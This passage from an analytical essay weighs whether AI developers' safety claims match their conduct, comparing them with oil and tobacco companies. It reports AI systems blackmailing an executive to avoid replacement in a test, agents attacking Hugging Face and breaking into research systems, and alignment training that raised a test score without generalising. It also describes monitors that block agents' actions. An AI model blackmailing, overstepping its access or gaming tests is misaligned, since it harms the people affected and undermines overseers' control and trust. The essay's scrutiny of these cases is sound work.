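Researchers use "mission drift" to mean that an organisation's commercial purpose gradually replaces its social one. Ebrahim studied it long before he read OpenAI's tax form, in a 2014 paper with Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair on the governance of social enterprises. They distinguished organisations whose customers are the people they mean to help from those that earn money from one group to help another. The second kind can neglect its beneficiaries without losing sales. They argued that special legal forms do not solve this problem by themselves and that much depends on the board.

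AI developers face more commercial pressure to prevent some harms than others. A business that pays for Claude or ChatGPT benefits when the model makes fewer mistakes, and will leave if it makes too many. A catastrophe would fall mostly on people who are not customers of the company that caused it, so the developer would see very little sign in its sales that it is neglecting them.

Ben & Jerry's tried to keep its social mission by contract. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, they agreed that an independent board would look after the mission while Unilever controlled finance and operations. In 2021 the board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever owned the assets, so in 2022 it was able to respond by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued sales in the occupied territory. The board sued, failed to get an injunction and settled.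 Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

The New York Times Company has sold shares to the public since the 1960s, but a family trust controls a second class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors. The trust's stated aim is to preserve the newspaper's independence. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley fund manager campaigned to end the arrangement, and shareholders withheld about 42% of the public votes from the directors. The family kept the arrangement, Morgan Stanley sold its stake, and the newspaper is still independent.

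Anthropic's structure is closer to the newspaper's, since its trust elects most of the board and does not have to rely on a contract with an owner. This structure should hold up fairly well against investors who want higher profits. But a family trust guards against outsiders, and Anthropic's most criticised policy change came from inside the company, nine months before it had any public shareholders.

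### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause the training or delay the release of more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. The policy always allowed for revision, and it mentioned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In February 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic stopped promising to pause unilaterally.

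Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

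The first two reasons explain why Anthropic could not persuade others to act, but not why it should stop promising to act itself. In cases of doubt, it had applied the stricter safeguards. The third reason is better, but incomplete. A company may be unable to build perfect security alone, but it can always stop if it is willing to lose its place at the frontier. The change therefore makes sense only if that place is worth more to safety than the promise was.

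Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes goals it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them. It also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Some commitments now depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix for these conditional commitments.

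*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was harsher. She thought Anthropic had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected everyday harms, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

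A company can keep the reputation it earned from a promise after the promise is gone. When Anthropic defended itself against Jacob Coxon's accusations in September 2026, it pointed to the same policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described as setting out when to slow development. A reader who remembered the 2023 version could easily have thought the old promise still stood.

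### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is what its chief executive calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated it in November. The argument is that when a careful company publishes its safety techniques, others adopt them. Its good practices attract talented people, so competitors copy them to keep their staff. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

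He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He concedes "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He admits to mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has pulled other developers toward safer practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, as Anthropic points out, and California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish such documents. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But some developers would have adopted frameworks without Anthropic, because governments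 were pushing in the same direction. Britain asked companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and sixteen developers, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The acceleration is just as hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist, that its example cuts everyone's risk by a tenth, and that the faster race it causes raises the risk by 15%. The result is

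0.20 × 0.90 × 1.15 = 20.7%,

slightly worse than without the company. If the faster race raised the risk by only 5%, the result would be 18.9%, and the strategy would have worked. Nobody knows either percentage. When the lawyer and AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine criticisms of Anthropic in October, Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions it had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law and delaying a powerful model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange and agrees that the costs were substantial. They are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, but they measure neither how much its competitors improved nor how much faster they ran.

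Zarkesh thinks the acceleration has been larger than Anthropic admits. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. A change that large needs a better defence than Amodei's, which is roughly that the strategy was always the same.

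If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices because it leads, they may also copy its retreats from them, as GovAI feared in February.

### The November statement and Soares's essay

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, by November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories and Anthropic had raised over $81 billion.

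The introduction to the statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it portrays itself as a safety company. This is a complaint about safety-washing, which explains how the leaders of PauseAI could sign beside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. They agree that Anthropic's image does not match its conduct, even though they disagree about what a safe company would do. The number of signatures adds little evidence for the complaint, since most signatories are outsiders who know only what the public knows. A few also have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

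The charge that Anthropic is racing is well supported, because the company told investors that its business depends on using AI to build better AI. But it has begun to slow down a little. Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety work.

It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February change "quietly", because it announced the change the same day with a long explanation. However, the announcement never mentions pausing, so a reader could finish it without learning that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise.

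The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. It would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated existing proposals and left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He also said the company had argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of self-serving lobbying.

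Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, made a more demanding argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026). He says AI leaders excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. He does not claim to know whether that excuse is good enough, but he argues that anyone who relies on it takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that make racing seem necessary. He thinks Amodei falls short of this even in interviews. When Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon's criticism was mainly about Anthropic, and said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In a 2023 interview, he had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation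 at between 10% and 25%.

Amodei's November essay comes closest to an answer. He proposes laws that would require outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement and slow the whole frontier, and Anthropic has taken first steps on its own. That is an attempt to change the circumstances, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has done everything in its power. Zarkesh suggests testing this by whether Anthropic's leaders would accept an agreement to slow down even if they lost their position under it. They may find that hard, because any agreement will suit some developers better than others, and they can always find reasonable objections to one that doesn't suit them.

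Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have built a company worth $1.5 trillion on the belief that AI can be built safely. The 2023 policy tied stopping to written conditions, so outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had met them.

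## Telling safety spending from capability spending

Outsiders can't check what the leaders of an AI company believe, so spending looks like better evidence of how much they care about safety. Critics of oil companies have long compared what the companies say about clean energy with what they spend on it. That comparison works because oil companies mostly pay for clean energy and oil separately. It is harder to make for AI developers because the same money often pays for both safety and capability.

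### Wind farms and oil fields

A wind farm and an oil field each have their own location, construction bill and output, so an accountant can record them separately. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) relied on this separation in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* to test the four companies' claims for 2009–2020. They counted 39 keywords in the companies' annual reports, then scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. Finally, they examined production, earnings and capital spending (money spent on long-lasting assets).

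Shell's mentions of "renewable" rose from 3 to 91 over the period, and BP's use of climate-change terms rose from 22 to 326. But between 2010 and the third quarter of 2018, clean energy's share of capital spending was only a little over 2% at BP, 1.33% at Shell, and 0.22% and 0.23% at the two American companies. Shell had promised to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it published a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion.

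ExxonMobil and Chevron never published their annual spending on clean energy, and BP and Shell did so only in some years, so Li and colleagues used rough figures compiled by other organisations. These figures may mix research with working power plants, and carbon capture makes up a large part of the low-carbon total for Chevron and Shell. How green carbon capture is remains debatable, because companies have often pumped the captured gas into old fields to force out more oil. That question doesn't affect the judgement of Chevron, whose low-carbon share was below a quarter of 1% even with everything included.

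*Oil and gas industry's marginal share of global renewable energy* (Llavero Pasquina and Bontempi, 2025) measured ownership of power projects instead of spending. It covered the 250 largest oil and gas producers, which account for 88% of world output, and their stakes in 3,166 wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal projects. The companies owned about 1.42% of the world's operating renewable capacity, according to Outlook Business' *World's Largest Oil, Gas Companies Involved in Under 1.5% Renewable Energy Projects*. TotalEnergies owned the most, and Llavero Pasquina told Reccessary that American oil and gas companies effectively had none (*Big Oil isn't part of the clean energy push, despite its claims*).

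A share of world capacity doesn't show how much any one company has changed, since it also depends on what everyone else builds. Shell's own output is better evidence. Renewable sources provide 0.35% of the primary energy it produces, according to The Lens' *Study*.

### Safety work that improves the product

A company can use the same chips to train an AI model and to test it for dangerous abilities, and a single training run can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

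Training from human feedback serves both safety and capability. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version of the method in 2017. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also made language models much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method.

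Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is further from the product. Anthropic used it to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested, which no customer would pay for. But understanding a model better can sometimes help engineers build a better one. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that detect and continue repeating sequences. Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), used a test of that ability while designing a more efficient alternative to the usual kind of language model.

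Monitoring agents falls somewhere between safety and capability spending. Anthropic has a system that checks what its internal agents are about to do and can stop them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. That comes to roughly 21,000 blocked actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff look at the 50 or so most urgent.

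The monitoring could stop an agent trying to escape control. But even a company that didn't care about catastrophe would want to stop its agents from wrecking its systems. Monitoring also makes it less risky to give agents more of the research. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The monitoring therefore makes the agents safer and probably helps Anthropic build the next model sooner.

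Some safety researchers consider these side effects a serious drawback. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that researchers should look for work that improves safety relative to capability. On this view, a project that advances both may leave the world no safer, because it also speeds up the development of more dangerous models.

People often reply that an unreliable model is also unsafe, which is true of accidents. An agent that misreads an instruction can delete a hospital's records, so training it to follow instructions better protects patients. The reply doesn't work for misuse, because fraudsters benefit from a reliable model as much as hospitals do. A model with harmful aims of its own would also be more dangerous if it made fewer mistakes.

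Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, defended the method differently in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that withholding it would at best have slowed progress for a while, with faster and more abrupt change afterward. If he is right, the research did less to speed up AI than its critics fear. But a company can then also claim less credit for using the method, since its competitors would have adopted something similar for commercial reasons.

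### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how the company divides its computing power (compute). Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety research used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. Counting only AI-based research and development, the share was about 12%.

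Anthropic did not count work as safety research if it also advanced capability. It also left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. It therefore called the figures conservative, and added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. The second point is fair, since the human-feedback training of the largest model in the 2022 OpenAI study greatly changed how the model behaved with less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

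The rule about mixed work matters most. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research and development. It spends 6 units on work that only improves safety, 14 on work that serves both ends, and 80 on capability. Depending on how much of the mixed work it credits to safety, its safety share could honestly be anything from

6 / 100 = 6% to (6 + 14) / 100 = 20%.

A company that splits the mixed work evenly would report 13%. None of these figures is false, but a reader learns very little from one without knowing how the company counted the mixed work.

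Anthropic chose the strict rule and explained it, which a company trying to exaggerate its safety work would have had little reason to do. But the strict rule also hides differences between companies. If a second company spent 6 units on pure safety work and nothing on mixed work, it would report the same 6% as the company in the example, despite doing less for safety.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to publish their compute use every two weeks, so that outsiders could verify an agreement to slow down. They would count any work with a positive effect on capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. To make cheating harder, they would also require companies to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects and let an outside auditor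 check the figures.

In one example of a compute disclosure, a company devotes 64% of all its compute to capability research, 4% to other research, and 4% to safeguard classifiers. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The other research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute (4 / (4 + 64) ≈ 5.9%). If the company counted the classifiers together with the other research, it could report 8% of all compute.

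Dean and Larsen's scheme would be better at catching a company that secretly continued its capability work than at measuring its safety work. Research that doesn't advance capability doesn't necessarily improve safety. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percentage points, even if companies tried hard to cheat. In their example, pacing cuts capability work from 66% of compute to 20%, and an auditor could detect a change that large despite a 6-point error. But the same error could exceed an entire 4% research budget.

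One week may also not be typical. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, while everything else uses 94 when a large model is in training and 54 when none is. Safety's share would be 6% in the first kind of week and 10% in the second, with no change in the safety work. A single week can show roughly how Anthropic was dividing its compute in mid-July, but not whether safety's share was rising or falling. Outsiders can't yet check even that week's figures, although Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access to the data.

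A small percentage can still be a lot of money. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development (a share made up for illustration), 6% of the research and development spending would be about $300 million in three months.

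Comparing Anthropic's 6% with BP's 2% doesn't show that Anthropic is three times as sincere. An oil company could in principle move all its capital into clean energy, and many of its critics would like it to, but nobody wants an AI developer to spend everything on safety research and build nothing. There is also no agreed target for safety spending. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and related work. We can't tell from the 6% whether Anthropic comes close, because that figure doesn't show how large the mixed work was.

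OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published an equivalent figure, though OpenAI once made a promise about one.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning AI far more capable than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

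Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Even people at the company were unsure whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded. They tied it to the compute OpenAI had secured by the summer of 2023, while its total kept growing. Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute at about threefold a year. Suppose its compute grew at that rate, from 100 units in the first year. Over four years it would use

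100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units.

If the team received 20 units every year, it would get 80 of the 4,000 units, or 2%. If it received 20 units over the whole period, it would get 0.5%. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise as worded and still given the team far less than most readers of the headline expected.

Fortune reported that OpenAI did not keep the promise, even on the more modest readings of it. That alone doesn't prove the 2023 promise was safety-washing, because a company can make a promise sincerely and then find it too expensive to keep. But OpenAI kept whatever trust and recruits the announcement had brought in, and it has not published an accounting of what the team received.

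Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI promised 20% of a fixed amount of compute to one research problem, while Anthropic's 6% measures safety research in general over one week. OpenAI reportedly fell short of its promise, whereas Anthropic published a figure, which suggests that a measured share, even an imperfect one, is more useful than a promised one.

Such promises may still be worth having. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, a lab loses little by committing to a safety share before anyone knows how well the safety methods will work, unless safety work also advances capability. This exception is large in practice because so much safety work also improves the product.

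### What an indifferent company would have bought

Carbon markets test projects for additionality, which works better than sorting them by purpose. Spending is additional only if it would not have happened anyway for other reasons. A landowner can sell carbon credits for leaving a forest standing, but if nobody was going to cut it down, the buyer's money changed nothing. For AI, the test is whether a company indifferent to safety would have bought the same thing.

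The test can give surprising results. Imagine that the company in the earlier example has a competitor that cares only about profit. The competitor would buy 10 of the 14 mixed units, because they improve the product. It would also buy 1 of the 6 pure safety units, because the law requires some tests. The additional spending is then

(14 − 10) + (6 − 1) = 9 units.

So 9% of the company's research compute goes to safety work that an indifferent company would have skipped. Anthropic's rule would leave out some of that 9% because it is mixed work, but would count the legally required test. The company deserves no special credit for that test, even if it is valuable.

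Nobody can observe what a company would have spent if it were indifferent to safety, just as nobody can observe what would have happened to a protected forest without protection. Competitors' spending offers a rough substitute. If every developer trains its models from human feedback, including those that dismiss catastrophic risk, then most of that spending is probably not additional. If only one developer pays for a certain kind of safety research, that spending is more likely to be additional. The comparison is less reliable when companies copy one another, because a practice one company adopted for safety may later become an ordinary cost of doing business.

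### Safety measures with a visible cost

Additionality is easiest to argue for when a company gives up something it could have sold. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A company indifferent to safety would have little reason to do this, since hacking skill also helps customers find holes in their own software.

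The removal lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, roughly doubling the share of the test it failed. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain it could have made. The safety measure seems to have been real, but the new model was still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Outsiders have to trust Moonshot about the original 90.5% score because they can test only the released model. Anyone can download that model, so someone with the right data could try to train the missing skill back in.

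Moonshot may have had other reasons, such as avoiding trouble with regulators. A visible cost narrows the possible motives without leaving only one.

Delayed releases need the same scrutiny. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March. The delay may have kept Anthropic from gaining the position that ChatGPT has held since. Holding Claude back is good evidence of additionality, though nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how much Anthropic could lose by waiting, and a young company might have waited for commercial reasons too.

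In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, citing the risk of misuse, and then released it that November. The company had no commercial product at the time, so it lost no sales, and the decision brought it a great deal of attention. Critics called it a publicity stunt. Because OpenAI gave up so little, the decision is weak evidence that its concern about misuse was sincere, but this doesn't prove the critics right.

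Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A two-week stop sets back a company racing its competitors, but even a company indifferent to safety would probably have stopped for a few days to secure its own research systems, which the agents had also broken into. OpenAI's longer hold on its largest planned training run is better evidence that it was doing more than protecting itself. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is also better evidence, unless the faults that safety tests found would have driven customers away too.

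A company can make sacrifices for safety without slowing its capability research. In Gan's model, a lab can instead take the extra compute for safety from its customers. In one version of the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Extra safety research, most of it early on, cuts this to 51% when the compute comes from customers. That is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. But a critic who looks only for delayed models could miss a company that was making a real sacrifice by serving fewer customers.

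Some additional measures cost almost nothing. OpenAI already had a monitoring system but left it off before the attack on Hugging Face. Running it would barely have shown up in any account of the company's compute.

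## Research paid for by the industry it concerns

Cigarette companies paid outside scientists to study smoking and health for more than forty years. AI developers now carry out or fund much of the research on AI safety, and only they can study the models they have not released. Critics suspect that this research, like the tobacco industry's, exists to reassure people. But tobacco money corrupted science in several ways, and not all of them have a counterpart in AI.

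### The Council for Tobacco Research

According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, the public relations adviser to the cigarette companies, persuaded their chief executives to fund research instead of shunning science, and to amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. The committee they set up in 1954 became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. In 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept those figures and think a considerable amount of the research was good.

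Good science suited the tobacco industry as long as it didn't examine the effects of smoking. A biologist with a grant to study how cells become cancerous could do excellent work for years without investigating what cigarettes did to them. The grants were also good publicity. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the Council had supported. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) described tobacco grants as a large and growing source of money for basic biomedical research. By then, a handful of institutions had forbidden their researchers to accept tobacco money.

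A board of respected scientists advised the Council, but some grants bypassed it. According to Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions from 1966. Their "special projects" received at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991, and the lawyers helped to design the research and spread the results. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which drew on leaked company documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of projects. Law firms also paid for research on genetics, stress and low-protein diets, any of which might explain a smoker's illness without blaming cigarettes. In 1978 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that special projects had helped to find scientists who might testify for the industry.

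The Council spent far more on its other research than on the special projects, which probably made the projects more effective, because a witness funded by a body known for sound science is more convincing than one on a cigarette company's payroll. An earlier general counsel of the same company called the Council the "best and cheapest insurance" the industry could buy, according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*.

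In a 1972 memo reproduced by SourceWatch, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute described the tobacco industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Conferences were one way to publicise disagreement. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from 11 symposia on passive smoking, six of them sponsored by the industry, with 100 journal articles. They found that 46% of the symposium articles agreed with the industry that the smoke was harmless, compared with 20% of the journal articles. Only 22% of the symposium articles disclosed who had paid for the work, compared with 60% in the journals. None of the symposia had peer review, but the industry cited their articles to regulators.

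### Barnes and Bero on passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, tested whether reviewers' conclusions were related to their funding. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. A review summarises other people's studies, so honest reviewers with the same evidence should usually reach similar conclusions. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported the results.

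| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| Without known ties | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were higher for authors with ties by a factor of

(29 × 65) / (2 × 10) ≈ 94.

After adjusting for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found an odds ratio of 88, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477. The BMJ wrongly reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to reach the conclusion. They were about seven times as likely (94% compared with 13%). An odds ratio is close to the relative likelihood only when the outcome is rare, as lung cancer is, and this conclusion was not rare.

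Industry ties were the only factor clearly associated with a review article's conclusion. Peer review made no detectable difference, and the estimate for the article's quality was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not have taken it into account.

The study can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have paid scientists who already thought passive smoking was harmless, which would produce the same table. The difference matters little to someone reading the reviews, because in either case the industry's money amplified one side of the argument.

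The pattern continued after the dispute over passive smoking. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies without financial conflicts of interest, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry.

### AI companies' money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Among professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, 32 of the 33 whose history they could establish (97%) had some financial tie to these companies, through a grant, a doctoral fellowship or an internship.

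The 97% figure is often quoted without its qualifications. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) repeats it without mentioning that it leaves out 16 professors whose ties were unknown. If none of the 16 had ties, the share would be 32 out of 49, or 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. The figure also counts someone who had a summer job at Google ten years earlier. Direct grants are a better measure of dependence, and 58% of the ethics professors with known funding had received one. The share was the same among AI professors in general, so there is no sign in the data that companies were singling out their potential critics.

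Abdalla and Abdalla collected this data before ChatGPT existed, and they recorded who had taken money but not what the recipients concluded. The data is therefore evidence of the conditions for bias, whereas Barnes and Bero measured a difference in conclusions. There is some evidence that companies interfere with their own staff's work. According to leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams before writing on certain subjects.

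Industry is still prominent in the field. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Hiscott cites a 2024 finding that papers written entirely by industry authors were about 73% more likely to be highly cited than purely academic ones. That could reflect better equipment as easily as undue influence.

Casper and colleagues are more worried about what companies leave out. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions that led to them. Although the chatbot's behavior was public, other developers could not learn how to avoid repeating it. Casper and colleagues write that the code and methods behind most leading AI systems were public before 2020.

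They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article on how much evidence AI laws should require had company ties that the article did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta. The article later included a note that several authors had other affiliations, but it still did not name them.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The opposite might be expected if AI companies were copying the tobacco industry's use of research. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulation through public comments alone. But a company that can meet officials in private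 doesn't need to cite research in public comments, and citation counts don't show whether the cited research was sound.

### Companies that publish bad news about their own models

Philip Morris secretly owned a laboratory in Germany whose scientists found that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The company's executives decided which results to release, and they did not release that one. AI developers, by contrast, have often published unfavorable findings about their own systems.

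In June 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which they gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figures don't predict how often this would happen in a real office. Even so, a company that only wanted to reassure people would not publish them.

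Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reported a limit of alignment training. In experiments on older Claude models, training directly on situations like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. A developer that used this method and published only the test score would have overstated its progress. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

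OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face was at least as damaging, because the behaviour was real and another company was the victim.

Scientists at these developers do find problems, unlike the company scientists in the simple version of the tobacco comparison. But the problems they report often come with a remedy or concern a model that the company is about to replace. When researchers find a fault and then reduce it to about zero, their paper makes its sponsor look competent. The German laboratory's finding could not do this for the cigarette companies, because none of them had a fix for the smoke.

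Independent research is also harder in AI than it was on smoking. A university can study models with downloadable weights, but it can't afford to train a frontier model, and it can't examine the internals of GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI lets it. Abdalla and Abdalla call critical work nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to accept conflicts of interest. A medical researcher who took tobacco money could usually have studied smoking without it. Many AI safety researchers who work for a developer could not do the same research anywhere else, so their choice of employer is weaker evidence of their motives. This dependence also gives the employer more power over what the public learns.

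### Distorted results and distorted agendas

A sponsor can distort a study by changing its conclusions. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares drafts of a review funded by Philip Morris. After company executives commented on the first draft, its author softened his conclusion about smoke and infant deaths.

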